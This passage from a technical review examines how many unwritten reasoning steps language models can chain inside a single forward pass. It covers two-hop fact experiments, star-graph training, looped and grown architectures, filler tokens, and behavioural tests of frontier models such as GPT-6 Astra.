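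Balesni and colleagues were surprised by this difference between real and invented second facts. Wang and colleagues' storage account may explain it. Facts about a real programming language have probably served as the second hop many times in pretraining, so the upper layers may hold them, whereas Hay's birthplace had never served as one. But when Balesni and colleagues trained only the lower layers of Llama 3 8B on the first facts and only higher layers on the second ones, the model still couldn't combine them. This more direct test counts against the simplest version of the explanation.

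They suggest that the model represents Hay differently when it is about to output the name than when it reads the name in a question. The second lookup may work only with the representation it was trained on, even if the fact is stored in the right layers. They also tried training the model to make the bridge entity readable in a middle layer, which worked on the training questions but not on new ones.

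These failures don't rule out teaching models to combine invented facts through fine-tuning. Each chain in the training data had at most one two-hop fact for its two single facts, far below the ratios at which Wang and colleagues saw grokking, so training put little pressure on the models to stop memorising.

### Star graphs and a single distance

Xu and colleagues used a task that requires no stored facts. It is based on a star graph, in which several branches of equal length spread out from a central point. The prompt lists every link in random order and names the centre and the end point of one branch. The model must immediately output the first point on that branch after the centre. For example, if the centre is 7, the end point is 4 and the branch runs 7–2–9–4, the answer is 2. All branches look alike from the centre, so a model that can't trace the links can only guess.

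The paper calls this a three-step problem because the target is three links from the centre. But working backwards from the target, 4, takes only two lookups, first to 9 and then to 2. The prompt also states every link, so a model could in principle join links in pairs. An eight-step problem would take seven lookups one at a time, or three rounds of pairing. The paper's step count is therefore not the number of dependent steps in the network.

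Xu and colleagues trained each model on graphs with one distance and one number of branches, and gave it only the right answers to learn from. This prevented the model from learning short problems first. They tried 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches at each distance, and counted a distance as learned if the model clearly beat chance on any of them:

| Model | Training examples | Longest distance learned | Branch numbers solved there |
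|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 100,000 | 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10,000 | 3 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10,000 | 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2,000 | 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 2,000 | 5 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 4 of 5 |

The small transformer has 1.6 million parameters, so a very large increase in scale added only two steps. Giving it 16 or 32 layers, more heads or a wider residual stream didn't get it past three steps, although the larger models did better when there were many branches.

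The exact ceilings are less certain than the table suggests. Qwen 3 32B solved five-step graphs with four or five branches but stayed at chance with two, three or ten. Graphs with fewer branches are smaller, so difficulty alone can't explain the failures with two and three. The model seems to have learned the method in some training runs and not in others, so more runs might have raised some of the ceilings. The largest models also had the fewest examples, which makes it hard to judge the effect of scale. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data alone would help much, partly because performance drops so suddenly from perfect to chance. But when Yao and colleagues doubled their data, three-hop accuracy rose just as suddenly.

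Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, so they tested it with its written reasoning switched off. With three solved examples in the prompt, it beat chance up to seven steps and failed at eight. Without examples, it reached five steps. These figures don't measure what the model could discover from answers at a single distance, because its earlier training may have included path problems of many lengths.

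#### Finding a method and running it

The best fine-tuned models could handle longer graphs than they could learn from directly. After training only on five-step graphs, they beat chance at up to eight steps, though less reliably as the number of steps grew. Yet models trained directly on six-step graphs never beat chance. Fine-tuning can therefore reach weights that solve some six-step graphs, but it doesn't find them from six-step examples alone. Xu and colleagues distinguish between discovering a method and executing it, and the limit on discovery was lower.

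Execution also has a limit. On graphs longer than those in training, the models often named a point on the right branch that was too far from the centre. These answers made up 95% of Qwen 2.5 7B's errors. A model would make this mistake if it always went back the same number of links from the target. For example, if it learned to go back two links on three-step graphs, it would stop at the third point of the branch on a five-step graph instead of the first.

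The task becomes easy when models learn to write the path backwards from the target. Trained this way, the Qwen models solved 20-step graphs after about 20 weight updates. Xu and colleagues also taught the small transformer to write the path, then gradually removed the written steps from its training data. It then solved six-step graphs without writing anything, but only if they had two branches. With more branches, it still could not solve graphs longer than three steps.

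### Training on many distances at once

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, had already trained small transformers to search much further. The model was given a graph with one-way links and up to 41 points, and had to name the next point on a path to a goal. They designed the graphs so that rules of thumb wouldn't work and every search distance from 1 to 20 appeared equally often. A six-layer model learned to solve new problems almost perfectly at all these distances.

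A model that followed one link per layer couldn't search 20 steps in six layers. Saparov and colleagues found signs that their trained models use a version of the doubling method for graph connectivity, in which every point keeps a record of the points it can reach and each layer merges the records of connected points. The models often merged smaller records than they could have. This may explain why a model trained on distances up to 12 worked at 13 and 14 but no further, even though full doubling would have reached much further.

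The mixture of distances in the training data mattered. When Saparov and colleagues trained on ordinary random graphs, in which the goal is usually only a step or two away, the model did poorly on longer searches. Xu and colleagues argue that mixed training lets a model learn a short search first and then extend it, which their own experiment was designed to prevent. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. Saparov and colleagues let each position attend to later ones and used 883 million different examples, compared with 100,000 for the small transformer on star graphs. A direct test would train the star-graph model on several distances at once and change nothing else.

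Training on mixed distances doesn't always lead a model to learn the search method. As Saparov and colleagues increased the maximum graph size, fewer training runs succeeded, until almost none did. Larger models didn't learn the method more reliably, and models still had difficulty with larger graphs when allowed to write out the search.

### Why answers alone are a poor guide to long chains

Training changes the weights to make the right answer more likely. This works well if each part of a method improves the answer a little by itself, but the parts of a long chain often don't. On a five-step star graph, a model that traces two links back from the target reaches the middle of the right branch, but it can't use that to choose among the centre's neighbours unless it can also do the remaining lookups. The partial method scores no better than guessing, so training does little to reinforce it.

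Training in the star-graph experiments fits this explanation. The models first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which brought their accuracy up to chance. Some runs then jumped abruptly to near-perfect accuracy. In the runs that failed, the small transformer then memorised its training graphs, which improved its score on them without tracing any paths.

The training signal can fade quickly as the number of lookups grows. As a simplified example, suppose that early in training each lookup passes on only a tenth of the information it should, and that these losses multiply. The link between the model's partial method and the right answer then has a strength of 0.01 after two lookups and 0.00001 after five. The number of examples needed to tell a weak signal from noise grows with the inverse square of its strength, so it rises from about 10,000 for two lookups to about 10 billion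 for five.

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, proved a result of this kind for a task that alternates between k rearrangements stated in the prompt and k learned in training. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can compute the whole chain. But if the training data contain only full-length chains, the data or computation required to learn the task grows exponentially with k. The proof covers a broad class of learning methods that theorists use as a model of gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. When the data also include chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on, gradient descent can learn the task from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with k. This theoretical result is the same whether the short chains come first or all lengths appear together, whereas Yao and colleagues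 found that the order mattered a great deal.

Models that reason in writing face a similar problem if they learn only from final answers. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyses a small model that learns by trial and error to write out a path through a graph. The model learns a general method if enough of its training problems are short, but learning becomes infeasible as the share of short problems approaches zero.

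Extra serial depth does not help by itself either. Some models feed vectors from one forward pass into the next instead of writing words, which gives them more dependent steps. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), such models trained only on final answers did no better than models without the extra steps. The later steps received less of the training signal. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) also trains only on final answers but starts with short problems. It adds a hop and another vector step only after accuracy has stayed above 90% for five checks in a row, and its models eventually learn to answer questions with d hops using d − 1 vector steps.

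## Changes in training and design that put more layers to use

The weak use of upper layers in models such as Llama 3.1 70B could come from the training objective or from the architecture. The objective makes a model predict every token, including many that the earlier text doesn't determine. The architecture gives each layer its own weights and adds every layer's output to one residual stream. Csordás and colleagues argue that building models that reason by repeating layers might be the right remedy if the architecture is the cause, but not if the objective is. Researchers have since changed both the objective and the architecture, mostly in small models, and measured the layers again.

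### Leaving the question out of the loss

The wording of a maths question is largely arbitrary. Almost any number could follow "What is 7 +", and no amount of computation would help a model predict which one. A model that trains on every token still has to match the probabilities of these unpredictable tokens, and doing so may take up layers it could otherwise use to work out the answer.

Csordás and colleagues tested this by training models of 244 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic problems from the DeepMind Math dataset. Some models learned to predict both the question and the answer, and others only the answer. The researchers trained both standard transformers and MoEUT, a design that reuses the same layer weights at different depths. MoEUT also differs from a standard transformer because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

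Residual erasure showed that the standard transformer left the second half of its layers largely unused when it had to predict the question, much as Llama does. It used significantly more layers when it only had to predict the answer. MoEUT used more of its layers than the standard transformer in both cases, and the most when it was trained only on answers. In all the models, later steps of a calculation reached deeper layers than earlier steps did.

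All the models did well on problems like those in training. On longer multiplication and division problems, their accuracy was:

| Model | Trained on question and answer | Trained on answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Models that used more layers did not always solve longer problems. When both models had to predict the question, MoEUT used more of its layers but scored lower than the other model. The evidence on layer use is limited because it comes from inspecting four problems by hand, and every model got one of them wrong.

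The training objective seemed to make no such difference to the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B. Fine-tuning the model on arithmetic barely changed how it used its layers, even when the loss excluded the question.

### Meeting the same facts again

Sharing weights across loops could help when a model completes the first hop too late to use the layers that store the second fact. In a looped model, the next loop runs through those layers again, this time with the bridge entity in the residual stream. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes two-hop reasoning in looped models this way, with one loop recovering the bridge entity and the next querying the same memory.

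Even with access to a fact, looped models can still fail on it if it appeared only on its own in training. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, cite a finding from the *DiscoLoop* work that a bridge entity can be readable in the stream without being in a form the next loop can use, which may explain these failures. *DiscoLoop* passes a token embedding as well as the hidden state from one loop to the next, and reaches near-perfect accuracy on artificial multi-hop tasks.

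Massoli and colleagues also studied much longer chains, using models that *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) had trained on invented facts. One model runs a block of four layers six times, for 24 layer applications. On ten-hop questions, probes could read the bridge entities in the order of the chain. When the researchers replaced the current entity with one from another question at loops two to five, the final answer changed to match in 79% to 97% of cases. Random changes of the same size had this effect far less often. Within one more loop, the replacement affected each of the next two entities in at least 81% of cases and the third in 31% to 71%. The model therefore seems to follow two or three links per loop, which fits the expectation of about one layer per stored fact.

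This is strong evidence that a transformer can learn a long chain of dependent lookups. It doesn't show how much looping contributed, because the model was also trained on a curriculum of gradually longer chains, up to 13 hops, and the replacement experiments included no unlooped model.

The training objective also affects when a looped model recalls a fact. Massoli and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies and measured how well a trained lens could read each person's details at each depth. When the loss was applied only after the final loop, readability reached half its final level between 23% and 65% of the way through the computation, and later when the model had to memorise more people. Unlooped models of the same width and total depth reached that point 81% to 88% of the way through. But when they applied the loss after every loop and gave each loop its own output normalisation,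 the looped models' facts were almost fully readable after the first loop in all eight configurations. Slow recall therefore results partly from applying the loss only to the final output.

### Growing a model from its middle

Another approach changes neither the training objective nor the final architecture. Researchers train a shallow model for a while, copy a block of layers from its middle, insert the copy next to the original, and continue training. They repeat this until the model reaches its full depth. Each copy starts out identical to the original, but the two can diverge with further training. This method takes only about 80% of the usual training compute because the model has fewer layers in the early stages.

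*From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compared grown, looped and ordinary models. The table shows results for the larger of the paper's two model sizes, in which the full 24-layer model has 1.7 billion parameters. The reasoning primitives are artificial tasks such as copying words and finding the value of a variable.

| Model | Distinct layers | Layers run | Validation loss | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
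|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Grown | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 18.2% | 48.0% |
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 2.01 | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| All layers looped twice | 12 | 24 | 2.07 | 3.3% | 41.2% |
| Middle four looped four times | 12 | 24 | 2.05 | 6.9% | 39.9% |

The ordinary 24-layer model did much better than the ordinary 12-layer model on word problems, but no better on the primitives. The grown model beat the ordinary 24-layer model on both while predicting ordinary text equally well. It also had a higher depth score, and its predictions kept changing up to later layers. Since these two models share an objective and a final architecture, those factors cannot fully explain weak depth use, and the course of training also matters.

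Making better use of late layers does not necessarily let a model follow longer chains of reasoning. One of the primitives gives "a=3, b=8, c=a, d=b" and asks for c, which takes a single hop. On a version with two assignment hops, the grown model rose above chance after fine-tuning on 64 examples, while the ordinary model stayed near chance even with 128. This is encouraging, but many ordinary models can easily handle two hops.

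The grown models' internal structure is also ambiguous. In their 2025 study, Kapl and colleagues found a pattern that repeats every four layers, the size of the copied block. The third layer of each middle block depended directly on nearly all the layers before it, which suggests that it builds on earlier results. Yet swapping whole four-layer blocks did relatively little damage. This could happen if each block performs the same operation, such as one lookup, since swapping two of them would leave a chain intact, but it could also happen if the blocks make independent adjustments.

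In the 2026 experiments, running a middle block again without further training as much as doubled the grown models' accuracy on a word-copying task but rarely helped the ordinary model. This is some evidence that the block performs a reusable operation in the grown models. Most of the gain came from the first repeat, and more than two repeats often made results worse.

### What one loop is worth

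Looping costs as much compute as adding new layers, so it has to compete with them. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models to measure the exchange rate. In the main experiments, every model ran 20 layers per token: two at the start, two at the end and 16 in between. The middle could be 16 distinct layers or a smaller block that ran two, four or eight times. They then estimated how many parameters an unlooped model would need to reach the same loss on the same amount of text:

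equivalent parameters = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

Here N_once counts the parameters in layers that run once, N_rec counts those in the repeated block, and r is the number of loops. The exponent φ would be 1 if each loop were worth as much as a new set of layers, and 0 if repeats added nothing. The estimate was 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53. Four loops therefore make the repeated block worth about 1.9 times its parameters, but use four times its compute. A looped model with 410 million parameters matched an unlooped one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an unlooped model with 1 billion.

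The exchange rate, φ, depends on how the model is designed and trained. It rose to 0.65 when Schwethelm and colleagues added a second residual stream between loops, and fell to 0.38 when they saved compute by sending the training signal back through only the last half of the loops.

These values describe how well models predict text in general, which depends heavily on stored knowledge. New layers can store more facts, while another loop only gives the model another chance to use the facts it has already stored. For a chain of lookups, looping may help more than φ suggests. The study's results can't confirm this, because differences on maths word problems and reasoning primitives were no larger than the variation between runs.

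### Changing how layers pass on results

Growth of the residual stream may also weaken late layers, and *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that it is the main cause. Reducing this growth has had mixed results. *SiameseNorm* (2026) keeps the size of its main stream stable, and removing any one of its layers raises the loss more than in an ordinary model. But Kapl and colleagues tested LayerNorm scaling, which limits growth by shrinking the input to later layers. At 1.7 billion parameters, it gave a lower depth score than ordinary training, and accuracy peaked at an earlier layer.

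*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten designs at about 400 million parameters, making the deeper models narrower. Two designs, hyper-connections and full attention residuals, clearly benefited from more layers. Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones that the model learns to mix. Full attention residuals let each sublayer use its own weighted mixture of all earlier sublayer outputs.

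| Design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Strong dependence between later layers | Order of later layers matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |

The last two columns cover pairs of layers in the upper three-quarters of the 32-layer models. The first gives the share of pairs in which skipping the lower layer changed the upper layer's update by more than 45%. The second gives the share in which swapping the two layers changed the loss by more than 15%.

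This is direct evidence that the architecture affects how much late layers build on earlier ones, but the skipping scores may not be fully comparable. With attention residuals, each layer's input is a new mixture of earlier outputs rather than a running sum, so skipping a layer could change the difference between neighbouring inputs even if the layer between them computes the same thing.

### Letting lower layers read higher ones

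Back attention lets a model use its lower layers again without looping throughout training. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) first runs the model normally and saves its internal states. A lower layer then attends to the saved states from higher layers and adds the result to its input, and the model runs again from that layer. In "Mozart's mother's spouse is", a low layer at the last position can read "Maria" from a high layer at "mother", with most of the layers still left to find "Leopold".

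In a small addition experiment, a one-layer transformer scored 83.8%, a two-layer transformer scored 92.5%, and a one-layer transformer with back attention scored 93.8%. The last two scores are close because back attention runs the single layer twice, which gives that model a serial depth similar to the two-layer model's.

The results for pretrained models are harder to interpret because they compare each model before and after fine-tuning, and so include whatever fine-tuning would have achieved without back attention. Llama 3 8B rose from 11.5% to 47.8% on two-hop questions, and three other models made similar gains. But Llama 3 8B also rose from 21.1% to 88.9% on simple arithmetic word problems, which suggests that much of the gain came from learning the expected form of answer. The added parameters make up only 0.002% of the model, so they can't have stored many new facts. In an older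 Llama model, back attention worked best at layer 6 and less well at higher layers, as we would expect if the model needs the layers that follow. Back attention probably helps, but these experiments don't show by how much.

### From small models to large ones

None of these experiments tested a model as large as Llama 3.1 70B, and some effects changed with size. At 1.6 billion parameters, full attention residuals still gave deeper models a clear advantage, but hyper-connections no longer did, which Wang and colleagues attribute to less careful tuning. Growing became more useful with size, raising scores on the reasoning primitives by less than two points at 360 million parameters and by 13 points at 1.7 billion.

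It may also be possible to change an ordinary model late in training. For the last 15% of pretraining, Kapl and colleagues used more maths text and ran a four-layer middle block twice. The second pass raised GSM8K accuracy from 10.6% to 12.6% in the ordinary model and from 13.3% to 17.4% in the grown one. The gain is small, but it suggests that the failure to change Llama by fine-tuning on arithmetic isn't a general rule.

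Developers have begun to change the residual connections of large models. Wang and colleagues name Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 as examples, so measurements on Llama and Qwen may not describe newer models. But a new design doesn't guarantee better use of depth. A more efficient form of attention residuals, with settings taken from Kimi K3, did best at 20 layers and worse at 32. Its layers can attend only to saved summaries of earlier blocks. Before the model saved its first summary, its layers mostly reread the original token vectors, so about a quarter of the 32-layer model couldn't build on earlier results.

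## How many unwritten steps frontier models manage

Researchers outside the AI companies can't inspect the layers of most frontier models, so they have to estimate the number of unwritten steps from the models' behaviour. They ask a question that takes several hops, require an immediate answer, and add hops until the model fails. A model that guesses or remembers the answer will seem to have taken steps that it skipped, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the questions prevent both.

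### Chains of facts the model already knows

Greenblatt built a dataset of such questions from real facts. Invented facts would have made shortcuts easier to rule out, but Balesni and colleagues had found that models are much worse at combining facts they learned only in fine-tuning.

Each chain starts with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or a person's age at death. The number is then used to identify an element, a US state (by order of joining the union) or the winner of an award in a particular year. Longer chains continue to the state's flower, motto or number of counties, or to the winner's date of birth. One three-hop question asks for the flower of the Nth state to join the union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state is Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

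Greenblatt chose question types with so many possible intermediate and final answers that always guessing the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time at either stage. Missing knowledge explains few of the failures, at least for Claude Opus 4.5. The model answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

The table shows accuracy with and without filler, which here means a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question:

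| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4 managed 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. On four hops, every model was at or near chance.

Gemini's accuracy drops more steeply at four hops than its results at two and three hops would suggest. Going from two hops to three cut its accuracy from 60% to 34%, a factor of about 0.57. If a fourth hop had reduced accuracy by the same factor, it would have been about 19%. A model that runs out of layers would fail abruptly like this, but the four-hop questions may also contain harder hops. All ten of Greenblatt's published examples require finding an award winner's birthday or a state's number of counties, then using that obscure number for another lookup.

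Accuracy clearly depends on the type of fact. On a set of two-hop questions about better-known facts, Opus 4 with filler rose from 31% to 52%, although Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. A claim that a model can do two hops therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of fact.

The Gemini figures could also be inflated, because Google offers no way to switch off the model's written reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply for it and counted the answer as wrong if any reasoning came back. But OpenRouter, which relayed the requests, might have failed to return some of the reasoning. Greenblatt estimates a little under a 10% chance that this greatly inflated the results. Gemini's failures on four-hop questions are good evidence against it, since the model should have solved many of them if it had been writing out its steps.

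Opus 4.5 did much better when it didn't have to recall anything. Greenblatt put a table for each hop in the prompt, such as a list of the physics prize winners for every possible year, and repeated the tables and the question. The model then answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Each hop now only required matching text exactly, and the links were all available at once, so a model could join them in pairs. GPT-5.4 also had the links in its prompt when it succeeded on star graphs of up to seven steps. Neither result implies that a model could chain four facts from memory.

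### Adding facts instead of chaining them

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought, and set up two prediction markets to test this. One was on whether a model could add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly all 128 times Greenblatt posed the question.

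The other market asked for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which is lead (82). Opus 4.5 failed every time, while Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 20% of attempts without filler and 80% with it. Gemini got 36% with filler on Greenblatt's larger set of similar questions, which suggests that this one was fairly easy. The number of faces on a cube takes hardly any recall, and 6 is a small number to add.

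Models also gave approximate answers to longer sums. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro's answer to a sum of six recalled numbers was within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time. The correct totals had a median of 288, so the average addend was about 50, and leaving out a typical one would have caused a much larger error. So in most cases the model seems to have recalled nearly all the numbers in parallel and made any errors in the final addition. However, its answers tended to be too low, especially for sums of three or four numbers, so it may sometimes have skipped one.

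An approximate total is still marked wrong, and it is even less useful as an intermediate step. When the total is used as an atomic number, an error of one gives the wrong element. This may partly explain why accuracy drops so much when a model has to look up the result of a sum.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, the earlier models GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better at solving problems when they first produced filler text such as "a b c d e". *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) warned against assuming that larger models would fail too. The failures could reflect a limit on what transformers can compute or learn, or the ability to use filler might appear only at greater scale.

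Greenblatt's later tests support the second possibility. The main test set had 907 fairly easy competition maths problems, mostly from American and Hungarian school contests. Counting to 300 before the answer raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. This small gain is very unlikely to be chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷). A row of dots, 300 words of lorem ipsum, or stating the problem five times worked about as well as counting. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model to gain measurably from filler or repetition. Very large amounts of filler often lowered accuracy.

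The filler tokens themselves evidently matter, because the gain persisted when the instructions about them changed. Greenblatt's original prompt explained that the filler would give the model "extra space to process the problem", which could have signalled that a careful answer was expected. Opus 4.5 scored 50.4% without this explanation and 51.1% when the prompt called the filler "distractor tokens", the same as with the original wording.

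These maths problems involve a lot of arithmetic, so on their own they can't show whether filler helps with anything else. The chains of facts need almost no arithmetic, since adding 1900 to an atomic number to get a year just means writing "19" in front of it. Filler still nearly doubled Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions and Gemini 3 Pro's on three-hop questions.

#### More positions, but no more layers

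Filler works because each filler position can attend to the whole question and compute something from it. The position that predicts the answer can then use the results. According to a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, filler placed before the question wouldn't help, because tokens can't attend to later ones.

Filler tokens don't increase the depth available in a standard transformer, and neither does a longer prompt. The researcher fixes the filler in advance, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer as a chain of thought does. The model must therefore be doing more work in parallel or making better use of the layers it has.

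Many maths problems give the numbers before the question, so a model first processes the numbers without the question in context. If the prompt repeats the problem, the model can process each number in the second copy with the whole problem in context. Repetition also helps when a prompt lists links in an inconvenient order, because the model can use all the links in the first copy when it processes each link in the second.

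It is harder to explain why extra positions would help with a chain of recalled facts, since each lookup needs the result of the one before. A model could repeat the same lookup at several positions, so that the errors partly cancel. When there are few candidates, it might also use the filler positions to look up the later facts for all of them in advance. In the Pushkin question, one position could recall the flower of the 36th state, another the flower of the 37th, and so on for all fifty. Filler that counts from 1 to 300 would already contain the candidate numbers.

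There is no direct evidence that models do this, and one result is evidence against it as the main explanation. On two-hop questions, repeating the question helped Claude models about as much as counting did, even though repetition supplies no list of numbers. Researchers could test the idea by replacing the numbers with lorem ipsum on the same chains and checking whether the gain shrinks.

Gemini 3 Pro answered 18% of the three-hop questions without filler and 34% with it. Whatever the mechanism, the gain implies that a shortage of layers was not the only thing limiting the model, since it already had enough layers to answer 34%.

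### GPT-6 Astra's longer chains

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Soon afterwards, Subramani compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions. Subramani instructed each model to give the final answer in its first token. Each model answered 22 of the prompts 20 times and the other two 50 times. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 runs per model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

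The most informative questions form a series. The longest version starts from Albert Einstein's birth city, which is Ulm. The model has to find the longest river through Ulm (the Danube), then the national capital farthest downstream on it (Belgrade), then the inventor who gave that city's international airport its name. It must count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani left the final answers out of the post to keep them out of training data. The shorter versions start further along the chain:

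| The question starts from | Steps to the answer | Astra | Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |

The step counts include counting the letters as a step. Subramani puts the limits at roughly four or five hops for Astra and two or three for Sol when at least one hop needs a fairly rare fact.

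The samples are too small to distinguish Astra's 62% from its 70% statistically. Its 20% is four right answers out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 42%. More runs would narrow these ranges but would still test only one chain, and a different six-step chain might be much easier or harder.

A model might also skip some of the steps. Few airports are named after inventors, so Astra could guess this one without working out the river or the city. If it only guessed this way, the starting point should make little difference. But its accuracy fell from 100% to 20% as the chain grew, so the earlier links do seem to affect the answer. Part of the fall could still come from the question being longer and more confusing.

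Another pair of questions is easier to guess. Both ask for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as a certain grain. One version identifies the grain as the one used to brew sake. The other describes a flag, which leads to a country, then its national drink, then the grain. Astra got both right every time, while Sol scored 0% and 5%. A model could reach the answer by association, since there are only a few common grains and not many very famous physicists, but Sol almost never reached it.

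Astra never solved a puzzle that required working out a simple cipher from one example and using it to decode a sentence. Subramani estimates that people who know the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer any of the multi-hop questions that Astra gets wrong.

#### A much higher score on maths

That estimate seems surprising given a result from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the institute had models answer competition maths problems immediately and estimated how long people take to solve problems that a model gets right half the time. That time was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute concluded that Astra is much better at reasoning within a single forward pass.

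The two results need not conflict, because the time a person takes to solve a problem is a poor measure of how many dependent steps it requires. A person may spend half an hour looking for the right approach and then need only a short calculation. A model that recognises the approach at once needs only the calculation. A chain of trivia questions can't be shortened this way, because each question is easy but depends on the previous answer.

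The institute had limited time for testing, and it also warned that the model may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate. Greenblatt found evidence of this problem in competition maths. Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80–90% of the problems in well-known sets from past competitions, and it did no better on easy ones than on hard ones, which strongly suggests that it had memorised answers. Subramani at first suspected that memorisation explained Astra's maths score too, but dropped this as a general explanation after Astra did so well on newly invented questions.

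### Long calculations without recalled facts

LatentMathBench, a set of randomly generated calculations, tests longer chains and needs no knowledge beyond arithmetic. The original version gives starting values for four variables and then a list of updates. For example:

- a = 8, b = 9, c = 2, d = 3
- b = b − d, which makes b 6
- d = a + 1, which makes d 9
- b = b − c, which makes b 4
- c = d − b, which makes c 5

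The prompt shows only the formulas, each followed by a short comment where the model can work out the new value as it reads. The model must give the final value of one variable. A model's score is the number of updates at which it still answers correctly half the time. Astra scored about four times as high as Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as high as GPT-4. Anthropic's systems blocked the same requests to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 as possible attempts at reverse engineering, so the comparison covers only OpenAI models.

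A list can have more updates than dependent steps. In the example, the first two updates don't depend on each other, so a model could do all four in three rounds. In a longer list, some values are overwritten before anything uses them, so a model can ignore those updates.

The benchmark's developer then found that Astra could predict the result of some long calculations without doing all the steps. This is possible because multiplication and whole-number division produce some results more often than others. For example, repeatedly dividing by 3 and dropping the remainder turns 100 into 33, then 11, 3, 1 and 0, and almost any other starting number also soon reaches 0.

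Two new versions avoid such operations. One uses only swaps between variables, and the other uses addition, subtraction and XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. All the models scored lower on these versions, but Astra still led the rest by a factor of roughly three. Statistical tricks therefore explain some, but not most, of its original lead.

The swaps are still a doubtful test of serial depth. Small transformers have learned to track 100 rearrangements by merging neighbouring ones, so a high score could reflect the same parallel method. Addition and subtraction alone would be no better, because a model can add up all the changes at once. Mixing in XOR makes the order matter. Starting from 1, adding 1 and then applying XOR with 1 gives 3, but the opposite order gives 1. The version that applies such operations to a single variable is probably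 the best of these tests for a long chain, as the developer also concludes.

Scores on LatentMathBench can't be compared directly with hop counts, because its problems let the model start computing at the first line and hold each new value at the position of the matching update. In the Einstein question, the chain starts only at the last words, so all six steps have to fit into the few positions that follow. Each of those steps also requires recalling a fact or counting letters instead of doing a small sum.

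### Why Astra might be better

OpenAI hasn't disclosed Astra's architecture. *The Information*, a technology news outlet, reported shortly before the release that Astra loops its layers, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Raschka thinks the report is probably true. OpenAI's chief scientist has said Astra's computation depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would also fit a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

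If each update takes a fixed number of layers, doubling the depth should roughly double the number of updates a model can follow. The gain could be larger if some layers always do other work. For example, if a 100-layer model needs 50 layers to read the words and choose its output, it has 50 left for the calculation. A 200-layer model with the same overhead would have 150 left, three times as many. For doubled depth to produce the sevenfold lead over GPT-4, this fixed overhead would have to take up five-sixths of GPT-4's layers. Measurements on open models also suggest that deeper models spread the same work over more layers, in which case the overhead would grow too. Extra depth alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

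Looping could help more than the total depth suggests, because a model that identifies a bridge entity late in one pass can still use all its stored facts in the next. Subramani has come to favour this hypothesis, partly because a loop also passes back far more information than a single written token. Raschka describes experiments in which looping improved performance on multi-step maths but left the amount of stored knowledge almost unchanged, as the hypothesis predicts. Those experiments used much smaller models, however.

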